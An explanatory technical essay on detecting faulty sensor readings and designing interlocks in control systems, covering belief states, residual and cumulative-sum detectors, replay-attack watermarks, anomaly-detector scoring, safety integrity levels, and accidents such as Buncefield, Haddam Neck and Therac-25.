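The draining tank's true state could be worked out despite a fault in its only gauge because the calculation assumed that the error was constant. According to the counting result, this would be impossible for arbitrary errors. Designers can therefore make up for missing sensors by assuming more about how sensors fail, as long as the assumption holds.

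### Acting on a belief about the state

A controller often has to act before anyone can establish the state. Theorists model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Lanier, Xu and colleagues give the usual definition in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. It also has a probability O(o | s) of each observation o in state s, a reward, a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. The controller receives only observations, so its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, may depend on their whole history.

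Instead of storing that history, a controller can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each possible true state given everything observed and done so far. After each action and observation, it updates the belief by

new belief(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × belief(s)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. According to Lee's notes on robotics, any summary of the past must keep everything that can affect the future, because planning goes wrong if two histories with different futures share one state. A belief state meets this condition if the probabilities in the model are right.

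Suppose, from experience, that the gauge reading 2.1 m has a 95% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of reading 0.9 m low. In the draining tank, the next reading should be 1.89 m if the gauge is correct and 1.80 m if it isn't. If the readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 3 cm, and the next one is 1.80 m, the chance that the gauge is faulty rises from 5% to about 83%. In the metered tank, the expected readings are the same whether or not the gauge is faulty, so that chance stays at 5% however many readings are taken.

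In the draining tank, a controller can tell the two cases apart from several readings, but not from the latest one alone. Engineers can make this possible for a learned controller by giving it a longer history or an internal memory, but neither change would help in the metered tank.

### Why more training does not help

Two tank gauges both show 2.1 m, but one is correct and the other reads 0.9 m low. A controller receives the same first reading from each tank, so it issues the same command to each. The next readings are then also the same, and so are the next commands. This continues for as long as the controller runs, regardless of how it was made or how much data was used to make it. (If the controller picks actions partly at random, the readings and commands have the same probabilities for both tanks instead.) When the two tanks need different commands, at least one gets the wrong one.

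A network can learn general facts from training, such as how fast tanks of this type drain or how often their gauges go wrong, but it can't learn the bias of today's gauge unless something in the readings depends on it. This is true even if the designers use the true state during training, as they can in a simulator. A network trained to predict the level with the smallest average squared error would output about 2.15 m, the weighted average of 2.1 and 3.0, which is wrong for both tanks. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that the basic form of their method assumes each observation belongs to a unique state. Their extended version adds learned variables for cases where this assumption fails, but it computes them from the same observations.

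### Caution and probing

A controller that can't determine the state can still choose actions that are acceptable in every state it considers possible. If the metered tank is 4 m tall, stopping at a reading of 3.0 m leaves the true level at 3.0 or 3.9 m, and the tank doesn't overflow in either case. Stopping at 3.6 m would store more, but the tank would overflow if the gauge read low. If the odds are 95 to 5 that the gauge is accurate, the extra storage is worth the risk only if the harm from a spill is less than 19 times the benefit of the extra storage. The lower limit is safe only if the list of possibilities is complete, since the tank would also overflow at a reading of 3.0 m if the gauge read 1.5 m low.

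The other option is to act in order to learn, which control theorists call probing. Ordinary commands can't do this in a linear plant, because their known effect drops out of the equations. That is why pumping more liquid into the metered tank revealed nothing about a constant bias. Emptying the tank would reveal it, since the true level would be zero and the gauge would show only the bias.

An error in scale, by contrast, can be detected by changing the level by a known amount. The light liquid made the gauge show 0.7 times the true level, so a steady reading of 2.1 m could come from a correct gauge at 2.1 m or the faulty one at 3 m. But if the controller pumps in enough of the same liquid, metered by volume, to raise the level by 0.5 m, the reading rises by 0.5 m on a correct gauge and by 0.35 m on the faulty one. Because the unknown scale multiplies the level, the problem is no longer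 linear, and the choice of command affects how much can be learned from the readings.

Probing can disrupt operations or be dangerous. Emptying a tank interrupts production, and adding half a metre is safe only if the tank would have room for it even at the highest level it might now hold. An aircraft just after takeoff has little height to lose while its controls are tested.

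## How is a reading that has come apart from reality detected?

Observability determines whether the readings and commands contain enough information to reveal an error, but detecting it still requires a check. The simplest checks need only the limits of the sensor and the process. Others need a second signal, spare sensors, a model of the plant, permission to disturb the plant, or days of recorded data.

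### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects readings that the process could not produce, such as a level above the rim of the tank. A rate check rejects readings that change too fast. If the pump can raise the level by at most 2 cm a second, a jump of 50 cm in one second must be an instrument error. Cameras need a more elaborate check, such as Tesla's detector for degraded pictures, because no simple range separates a good image from a bad one. Range and rate checks catch broken wires and electrical spikes, but they miss wrong readings that are plausible. The Texas City transmitter's reading stayed on its scale and drifted down slowly, so it would have passed both.

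A program can also look for a frozen sensor by checking whether its reading changes too little, but this works poorly when the process itself is steady. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 stalled during functional checks and crashed near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors without the crew knowing. According to Code7700, an aviation website that quotes the French investigators, two sensors stopped moving at angles normal for cruise. Their readings therefore looked normal until the crew slowed the aircraft for a low-speed check.

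A validity check can also discard a correct reading. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the angle of attack had reached 41.5° when the airspeed fell below 60 knots. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft's systems then treated the angle as invalid, which shut off the stall alarm mid-stall. Over the next 75 seconds, the alarm sounded eight more times as the data briefly became valid again, always at angles of 38° or more. A stalled aircraft needs to gain speed, but doing so could therefore bring the warning back.

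### Comparing a command with its result

Liptak proposes an alarm for when a valve's position disagrees with its command. The alarm needs a short delay because valves take time to move. If a valve normally closes in 20 seconds, an alarm at 25 seconds allows for a slightly slow stroke.

This check depends on where the feedback comes from. In February 2017, workers at the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois found a broken valve in an emergency cooling system. The disc that blocked the flow had separated from the stem that raised and lowered it, and was stuck in the closed position. Lochbaum (2017), in *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant*, points out that the motor could still turn the stem as if to open the valve while the disc stayed in place. The signal from a switch that follows the stem would then match the command, so the alarm would not sound.

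Testing had not given any warning either. NRC's *LaSalle County Station, Units 1 and 2* (2017) reports that torque and thrust measurements in 2011 and 2015 showed no problem with the valve. On 8 February 2017, the valve passed a stem rotation check and a leak test. Three days later, workers could not fill the pipe behind it with water. The inspectors concluded that the disc really had moved during the leak test and that the connection broke within a few strokes afterwards. The tests correctly showed that the valve was working at the time, but they did not reveal how worn its internal threads were.

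The fault came to light when water failed to arrive. US federal regulations (eCFR) now require nuclear plants to supplement valve position lights with flow meters or other suitable instruments when they verify valve positions. Sound can also indicate whether a valve is open. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, evaluated microphone-like sensors that attach to the outside of a relief valve or its piping, where escaping steam is much louder than the background noise of a tightly shut valve.

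### Duplicate sensors and voting

A plant can measure the same quantity with three sensors and act only when at least two show that it has passed a limit. One stuck sensor then can't cause a false shutdown or prevent a necessary one. For a continuous quantity such as level, a controller can use the middle of the three readings. Liptak recommends both arrangements, partly because operators at Three Mile Island had stopped trusting their alarms.

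Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being faulty at any given time. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two sensors are faulty is about 0.03%. Now suppose that one fault in twenty has a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as a wrong calibration or freezing water. The chance of a shared fault is then 0.05%, which is higher than the 0.03% from independent faults. Adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor would barely help, because the shared causes would affect it too.

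The two frozen sensors near Perpignan showed 4.2° and 3.8°, so a comparison would have found them in good agreement. If the aircraft's third sensor was still moving freely, a two-out-of-three vote would have rejected the only correct reading as soon as the true angle changed. Sensors that work on different principles reduce this risk. For example, the tank's float and pressure gauge would give conflicting readings for the light liquid.

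### Residuals against a model

A model can replace some of those spare sensors. It predicts the next reading from past readings and commands. The residual, r, is the actual reading minus the prediction. The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, which is the estimator from the first section with its gain chosen to minimise the average squared error for known noise levels.

Residuals scatter even in a healthy plant, so the test compares each one with its usual scatter. It raises an alarm when

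r² / σ² > threshold

where σ² is the variance of the residual in normal operation. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this ratio has a chi-squared distribution, and tables give the threshold for any false-alarm rate. A threshold of 6.63 gives a rate of 1%.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single check made once a second would produce 864 false alarms a day. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) expresses this rate as an average run length, the mean number of checks between false alarms, which is one divided by the false-alarm rate. At 1%, a false alarm occurs every 100 seconds on average. Reducing false alarms to one a day requires a threshold of about 19.2. If the residual of a level gauge normally scatters by 3 cm, prediction errors of up to about 13 cm then raise no alarm, compared with about 8 cm at the 1% rate.

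*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses the version for several sensors, rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ describes how the residuals r normally vary together. In a healthy plant with m sensors, this statistic averages m. If two gauges usually err in the same direction, it rises only a little when both read high, but a much smaller disagreement between them can trigger the alarm.

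### The cumulative sum

An error of one standard deviation rarely pushes a single residual past the threshold, even if it lasts all day. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such small errors. Let s be the residual divided by its standard deviation. In the form that *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives for upward shifts, each step computes

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + s − k)

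and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with −s in place of s, catches downward shifts. In a healthy plant s averages zero, so subtracting k keeps pulling the sum back down. If a fault raises the average of s to 1 and k is 0.5, the sum grows by about 0.5 a step and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly ten steps.

The table compares this test with the single-reading test, at one check per second. The second row comes from a worked example by SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software. The other rows follow from the normal distribution and a standard approximation for cumulative sums.

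| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for an error of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading, threshold 3.07σ | about 8 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | about 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Single reading, threshold 4.39σ | 1 day | 47 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 10.2 | 1 day | 21 seconds |

Doubling h roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 185 times rarer. In the single-reading test, the same reduction in false alarms lengthens the delay far more. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the shift to be detected, which gives the shortest delay for that shift at a given false-alarm rate. A test with a small k suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, so a plant may run both kinds of test.

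The cumulative sum also limits an attacker who knows the tests and keeps every reading just within their thresholds. Such an attacker could hold the residual about 2.5 standard deviations from zero indefinitely without failing the single-reading test at its 1% threshold. With k = 0.5, the cumulative sum allows a long-run average of only half a standard deviation. Murguia and Ruths compare the detectors by how much damage an attacker can do under each without raising an alarm.

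### Errors that the estimator or controller hides

The estimator uses the same readings that the residual test checks, so a sensor error can shift the prediction towards the faulty reading. In Murguia and Ruths' equations, the error enters the residual directly. It also enters the estimate, and through it partly cancels the residual at later steps.

In the metered tank from the previous section, whose level changes only with the inflow, the cancellation is complete. If the gauge suddenly starts to read 0.9 m low and the filter's gain is 0.3, the residual is 0.9 m at first, then 0.63 m, then 0.44 m, and it falls below 3 cm after ten steps. A test with a 13 cm limit would typically raise an alarm for the first six steps and then stop, even though the gauge would still read 0.9 m low. In the draining tank, the residual would settle at a quarter of the error, about 22 cm, and the alarm would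 continue.

**A slow drift may never raise the alarm.** If the metered tank's gauge drifts down by 1 mm a step, the residual settles at 1 mm divided by the gain, or about 3.3 mm, which is a ninth of its normal scatter. After 900 steps the gauge reads 0.9 m low, and the cumulative sum with h = 5 would have raised roughly three alarms, compared with two for a healthy gauge. Cutting the gain to a tenth of its value would make the residual ten times larger and the drift easy to detect. But the estimate would then depend more on the inflow meter, and an error in that meter would look the same as gauge drift.

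A feedback controller can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects. If the draining tank's gauge reads 0.9 m low, the controller holds the true level at 3.9 m instead of 3.0 m, but the operator's chart shows a flat line at the setpoint, so an alarm for deviation from the setpoint doesn't go off. The fault does affect the controller's commands. A tenth of the liquid drains at each step, so the controller has to add 0.39 m per step instead of the expected 0.30 m. A residual that takes the commands into account can detect this, although a leak of 0.09 m per step would look the same, as in the previous section. The controller can hide valve wear similarly, by opening a worn valve further until it is fully open.

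### Testing the plant on purpose

Passive tests all fail against an attacker who records the sensors during normal operation and replays the recording while interfering with the plant. The replayed readings have the right range, rate, noise and agreement with each other because they are real readings from an earlier time. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that the attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the plant or its control logic.

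The usual defence is a watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands and keeps secret. Genuine readings respond to the current signal, whereas replayed readings reflect the one in use when they were recorded. Suppose the controller randomly varies the tank's inflow so that the level moves by about 1 cm more or less than planned at each step. If the residuals scatter by 3 cm, no single step would reveal a replay. Over about 160 steps, however, genuine readings would clearly correlate with the watermark, so the absence of a correlation would reveal the replay.

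A 2 cm watermark would detect a replay in about 50 steps, but it would disturb the level twice as much. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem. Their algorithm learns the plant's unknown parameters as it runs and converges to the watermark that would be best if those parameters were known. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* reports that other researchers have reduced the disturbance by applying the watermark only periodically, or avoided it by adding timestamps to the data. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) instead proposes feeding back the estimated state after a random delay.

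A watermark tests only whether the readings respond to commands, so it would miss the constant bias of the metered tank's gauge.

### Detectors trained on plant data

Writing a physical model of a plant with dozens of instruments takes a lot of work, so researchers also train detectors on recordings of normal operation. A typical detector learns to predict or reconstruct the readings, and its errors serve as the residual.

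Many of these studies use the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a small working plant with six stages and, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), an output of about five gallons a minute. The 2015 dataset covers seven normal days and four days with attacks. The same paper counts 41 attacks in it, while *PhaseNet++* (2026) counts 36 physical attacks. According to *SRLR* (2025), the data come from 51 sensors and actuators, and attacks make up about 12% of the test data. Because the attacks are deliberate manipulations, the results are only indirect evidence of how well a detector would notice a gauge that drifts by itself.

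Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared five trained detectors on SWaT and two other industrial testbeds. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. On SWaT's test recording, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal operating time, which would mean about 19 hours of alarms on an ordinary day. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from the data, flagged 1.3%. Normal operation had evidently changed between the training and test recordings in ways that triggered false alarms in most of the detectors, though the study did not identify the physical cause.

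Some of these detectors could still tell attacks from normal operation. A common measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with 0.5 for guessing. NSIBF, which combines a neural network with a Bayesian filter, had an AUC of 0.836 on SWaT despite its constant alarms. When Shi and colleagues based NSIBF's threshold on recent scores instead of the training data, it flagged 71% of attack moments and 3.3% of normal ones. The same change helped GDN, a detector that learns a graph of relations between sensors, much less. GDN caught only 16% of attack moments, with 10% false alarms.

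Another remedy is to keep updating what the detector treats as normal, using data from a moving 12-hour window. On WADI, a water-distribution testbed, this raised three detectors' AUCs by 0.20 to 0.34. On SWaT, it lowered GeCo's AUC from 0.887 to about 0.52, close to guessing. GDN also lost accuracy on SWaT as the window took in part of a ten-hour attack. This is the Kalman filter's slow-drift problem on a scale of hours. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent recovered most of GDN's lost accuracy but did not protect every detector.

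Shi and colleagues got the best average result, an AUC of 0.809, by updating only the detectors whose residuals had stayed far above their training level. Never updating gave 0.751 and always updating gave 0.759. An operator could not have used this rule as it stood, because applying it requires the whole recording. It also transferred poorly to short batch processes, where updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings for which the rule recommended it.

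Improving the model's predictions does not guarantee better detection either. On the third testbed, HAI, the researchers reduced GDN's error on normal data by 27%. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks attacks above normal moments, was 0.573 before the change. It fell to 0.452 when they recomputed the normal residuals for the improved model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old residuals.

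### Scoring a detector

Published scores for trained detectors are hard to compare, and for years a common scoring rule made many of them look better than they were. Under this rule, point adjustment, a detector that flags any moment of an attack gets credit for the whole attack. The rule has a reasonable motive, because one timely alarm may be all that an operator needs. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which it raises the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged moments that are real attacks, with recall, the share of attack moments that the detector flags.)

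But long attacks are easy to hit by luck. A program that checks once a second and raises an alarm at random on 1% of checks has a 95% chance of hitting a five-minute attack at least once. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced the effect on synthetic data, where random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 after adjustment. Adjustment does not always inflate scores much. In a test on a power-grid control system in *SRLR*, it raised one network's F1 only from 0.980 to 0.982, because the score was already close to the maximum of 1.

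Lyu also tested the proposed replacement measures, mainly on 250 data series with one anomaly each. None was easy to fool with a single run of a random detector. But under affiliation-F1, a popular measure, the best of three random runs came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the series. Under AUC, this took about eleven runs. Measures based on precision and recall were much harder to fool this way. Lyu did not test SWaT, whose dozens of attacks should make a random detector's AUC vary less between runs, but the case for reporting the number of runs applies there too.

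Even when a detector is tested fairly, its score depends on the choice of metric and test data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the metric and the test protocol. *SoK* (2023), a review of industrial intrusion detection, objects to scoring each moment separately, because an alarm that continues while the plant recovers from an attack is different from one raised during normal operation. Counting detected attacks and measuring the delay before each alarm would be more useful to an operator, but the review found few studies that used such time-aware measures.

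The share of attacks in the test data also affects how many flagged moments are real attacks. *PhaseNet++* avoids point adjustment, but its test set has 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows, so attacks make up 21% of it. Real plants are attacked far less often. After the threshold change, NSIBF flags 71% of attack moments and 3.3% of normal ones. At those rates, about three quarters of flagged moments would be real attacks if attacks made up 12% of the data, as in SWaT. In a plant under attack for one hour a year, about one in 400 flagged moments would be real.

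## How do interlocks protect a plant when its controller is wrong?

An alarm helps only if somebody believes it and acts in time. At Texas City, the high-level alarm stayed on for the ten hours before the tower overflowed. An interlock works without a human response because it links a measured condition directly to a valve, motor or beam.

### Permissives and trips

A permissive blocks an action until a condition holds, and a trip forces a safe action once a limit is passed. A microwave oven has both. It won't start with the door open, and opening the door during cooking cuts the power. On the 4 m tank from the earlier sections, a permissive could keep the inlet pump from starting until a switch shows that the vent is open. A trip could close the inlet when a float rises to 3.6 m.

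Neither device is designed to control the level. The float only has to detect whether the liquid has reached one point, which is easier to do reliably than measuring the level.

### Four design rules

An interlock needs to work even when the controller's parts fail, so engineers give an important trip its own sensor, logic and valve. A trip that relied on the tank's pressure gauge would have missed the overflow just as the alarm did, and a trip that used the controller's inlet valve could not stop the flow if that valve had jammed open.

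Equipment should end up in a safe state when it loses power. If electricity holds a valve open against a spring, a cut wire lets the spring close the valve, which stops the plant. If the valve instead needed electricity to close, a cut wire would disable the automatic shutdown without warning. Some equipment has no state that is safe in every situation. A reactor's relief valve may let pressure build up if it stays shut, and it lets coolant escape if it opens.

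A trip may go unused for years, so a fault can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. A proof test should check the whole chain by lifting the float and confirming that the valve closes, because testing only the electrical circuit would not reveal a stuck float.

Tests and repairs often require bypassing an interlock, which takes it out of service temporarily. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to inspect the redundant system before removing a safety system from service, and to check the removed system when it returned. Plants also had to notify the operators when a system was removed and when it returned. Manual valves that could block the auxiliary feedwater needed locks or a similar control.

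### How likely is a trip to fail when needed?

Two international standards cover the design of such systems. IEC 61508 applies to safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 adapts that approach to process plants such as refineries. According to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, IEC 61508 is now used mainly to develop products, such as instruments and programmable controllers, that plants then use under their own industry's standard. The third edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027.

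Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01. Both limits fall by a factor of ten with each higher level, up to SIL 4.

Suppose a trip develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ of 2 per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. The chance of a fault during the year is about λτ, or 0.0175. On average, the fault occurs halfway through the year and stays hidden for the other half. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore

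PFD ≈ λτ / 2 ≈ 0.009

The trip would fail in about one emergency in 114, which falls within SIL 2. Testing it twice a year would halve that probability. The failure rate λ has to cover the sensor, the logic and the valve together, because a fault in any of them stops the trip from working.

A second identical channel, able to close the inlet by itself, seems to help enormously. At time t after a test, both channels have failed with probability (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the year, or about 0.0001. But this assumes that the channels fail independently. Engineers usually correct for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels, with a factor β, the share of faults that have a shared cause. The formula becomes

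PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The table uses the simplified formulas from Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, sets β to 10%, and ignores repair times.

| Arrangement | Independent faults | Common cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | – | 0.0088 |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.00008 | 0.00088 | 0.0010 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.00025 | 0.00088 | 0.0011 |

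With two channels, about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from failures with a cause shared by both. The second channel makes the trip about nine times more reliable, but it would be about 85 times more reliable if the channels shared no causes of failure.

The result depends heavily on β, which designers have often set by judgement. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests a β of 15% for process transmitters, where an industry handbook had given 6%, and 12% for shutdown valves instead of 5%. In the example above, raising β from 6% to 15% would raise the failure probability of two channels from 0.0006, which is within SIL 3, to 0.0014, which is only SIL 2. The new values are averages and may fit a particular plant badly, because the installations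 differed widely and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault and that the trip is never out of service. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, describe a fuller measure that adds downtime for tests and repairs, and failures that no test reveals. These additions can easily be larger than the formula's result. For example, bypassing the trip for one week a year adds 0.019, about twice the failure probability of the single channel.

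### Haddam Neck: one instrument opened two valves

The Haddam Neck nuclear plant in Connecticut had relief valves like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island. Each had a block valve behind it that operators could close if the relief valve leaked or stuck. On 13 August 1979, with the reactor at full power, both a relief valve and its block valve opened although the pressure was normal. NRC's *Instrument Failure Causes Opening of PORV and Block Valve* (1980) traces this to a failed light source in a switching device in the pressure controller. The controller responded as if the pressure were too high. Pressure fell from 2,000 to 1,950 psi before the operator closed the valves.

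The relief valve and the block valve did not always depend on one signal. NRC (1980) explained in a letter to the plant's owner that the original design kept the block valve open in normal operation. The original relief valves leaked steam, so the plant replaced them in 1977 and kept the block valves closed to protect the new ones. A relief valve can't relieve pressure when its block valve is closed, so the same pressure channel now had to open both. This was a reasonable response to the leak, but it made the backup depend on the instrument whose errors it might have to correct. Even a loss of power to that channel would open both valves.

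NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1979), the plant's account, says that the operator overrode the signal and closed the block valve. According to the report, the public was safe because a separate trip would act on low pressure. An analysis of accident precursors for NRC found that the outcome would have been worse only if the operator had failed to close that valve.

When the fault recurred in February 1980, this protection looked less reassuring. The operator could close the relief valve from the control panel, but the automatic "open" signal to the block valve overrode its "close" switch. The crew had to operate a relay behind the panel, then trip a circuit breaker outside the control room to keep the block valve shut. If the relief valve had stuck open, they would have had no quick way to stop the leak. The NRC asked the plant to install, by the end of October, a switch that could override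 the false signal. The plant also replaced the switching device with a type that had no light source, which made the fault rarer but left the two valves linked.

### Buncefield: an independent switch that did not work

The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005 had a high-level switch separate from its gauge. *Buncefield*, published by Britain's safety and environment regulators (the Competent Authority) after the criminal trials, describes how both devices failed.

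Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the display stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. Three alarms relied on that gauge, so none could sound. Supervisors normally used these alarms to decide when to stop filling, and the flat reading gave them no reason to intervene. The high-level switch should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did nothing. Petrol spilled from the roof vents from 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded just after 6:01. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

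The switch worked on a different principle from the gauge. As the tank filled, its floating deck would lift a hanging weight, which raised a magnet and triggered the shutdown. A lever let technicians test the circuit without filling the tank. Raising the lever simulated a high level, and horizontal was for normal use. Lowering it disabled a high-level switch. The lowered position existed only because the manufacturer sold the same switch for detecting low levels.

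A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer didn't explain this clearly, and the installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay lowered after a test or fall later, so a test meant to reveal hidden faults could create one.

A fault created by a test lasts the full interval until the next test, while faults that arise at random between tests last half the interval on average. If technicians left such a lever down after one test in twenty, the average probability of failure would rise by 0.05, however reliable the switch was. The manufacturer later added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal. This is a better remedy than a warning about the padlock because it works even when technicians forget the padlock.

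The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't record every fault. Site management had also allowed tanks to operate without working switches. Tank 912 stayed in use from early April to July 2004 with a switch that staff knew was broken, and another busy petrol tank ran without a switch for at least nine months. An emergency stop button on the control screen had never been connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

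Comparing readings could have caught the stuck gauge, since petrol was entering the tank while the level reading stayed the same. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm for such a mismatch. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reports that the installed version already had a similar function, but nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The accounts differ on what the installed system could do, but under either account no such alarm was working.

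After the Buncefield accident, the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) made fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows up to one failure in ten emergencies, so sites still need accurate gauges and careful filling to keep emergencies rare. The gauge at Buncefield was sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year. If only one in fifty of those episodes would have led to an overfill without a trip, a trip that failed one time in ten would still have allowed an overfill every ten years on average.

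### Therac-25: software in place of hardware

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A rotating turntable placed a metal target and a filter in the beam's path for X-ray treatment, or beam-spreading magnets for electron treatment. The strong beam was dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong position.

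Machines before the Therac-25 generally had electromechanical interlocks that blocked the beam unless the turntable was in the correct position. The Therac-25's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed changes made during most of that time. The correction changed the turntable's position but not the beam settings, and no software check compared the two. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered, apparently because the beam had saturated the dose sensors. The operator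 therefore pressed the key to proceed, which gave him a second dose. He died five months later. The same error occurred at the clinic in April, and that patient also died.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault but harmed nobody, because separate hardware circuits monitored its beam and kept it from turning on when the fault occurred. At the University of Chicago, a physicist had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students used the machine. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual editing triggered the same bug. The trips had been evidence of a serious software fault for years, although they looked like a nuisance. The two models differed in other ways, but this is about as close to a controlled comparison of hardware and software interlocks as accident records offer.

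The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, shows how a software permissive can fail by itself. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through the setup routine added one to the counter, which could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press "set" at that moment, with the turntable in a position meant only for aligning the patient. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

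A consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable in September 1985, and Canadian regulators asked for one that November. AECL agreed to add one only in February 1987, after four more overdoses. It also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong. The sensor would probably have prevented the Yakima overdose, but it probably wouldn't have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in a valid position for electrons. The pulse circuit protected against both kinds of failure because it measured the radiation itself.

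AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. SIL calculations can miss design errors too, because their formulas describe equipment that fails at random over time. A design error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore also sets requirements for how carefully companies specify, design and check a safety system.

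### Where interlocks still fall short

A trip on high level works the same way whether the command to fill came from a written rule, an operator or a trained network. The reason a controller is wrong still matters, though, because interlocks also rely on sensors. At Haddam Neck, the false reading caused the automatic action.

Designers can reduce this weakness by measuring a simpler quantity in a different way, as with the tank's float. Some protection needs no electrical sensor, such as the safety valves Haddam Neck also had, which the pressure itself would open. Such devices can still jam, and a shared maintenance error can disable several of them. Backups can also become less independent over time. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

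Protecting against a hazard nobody has considered is harder. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents have come from omissions and other errors in the requirements, not from coding errors. At Three Mile Island, for example, starting the emergency injection pumps did not automatically seal the containment building, so another automatic pump moved radioactive water into a neighbouring building, where some of it overflowed. The NRC then told plants to make the containment close automatically when injection starts, except for the lines needed to cool the core.

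Engineers look for such gaps by asking systematically what each failure would do. They can also place the interlock as close as possible to the harm. The Therac-25's pulse circuit, for example, would stop a strong beam even if nobody knew the cause. Engineers then rely less on a long list of causes, but somebody still has to identify the harm and choose a limit, and the harm can be hard to foresee. The explosion at Buncefield, for example, was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected at the time.

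People learn to ignore or defeat protection that often trips falsely. Therac-25 operators saw so many harmless stops that pressing "proceed" became routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. In Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five times while showing no dose, and the operator restarted it after each of the first four. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canadian regulators wanted dose faults to force a full reset, but AECL at first only cut the permitted restarts from five to three.

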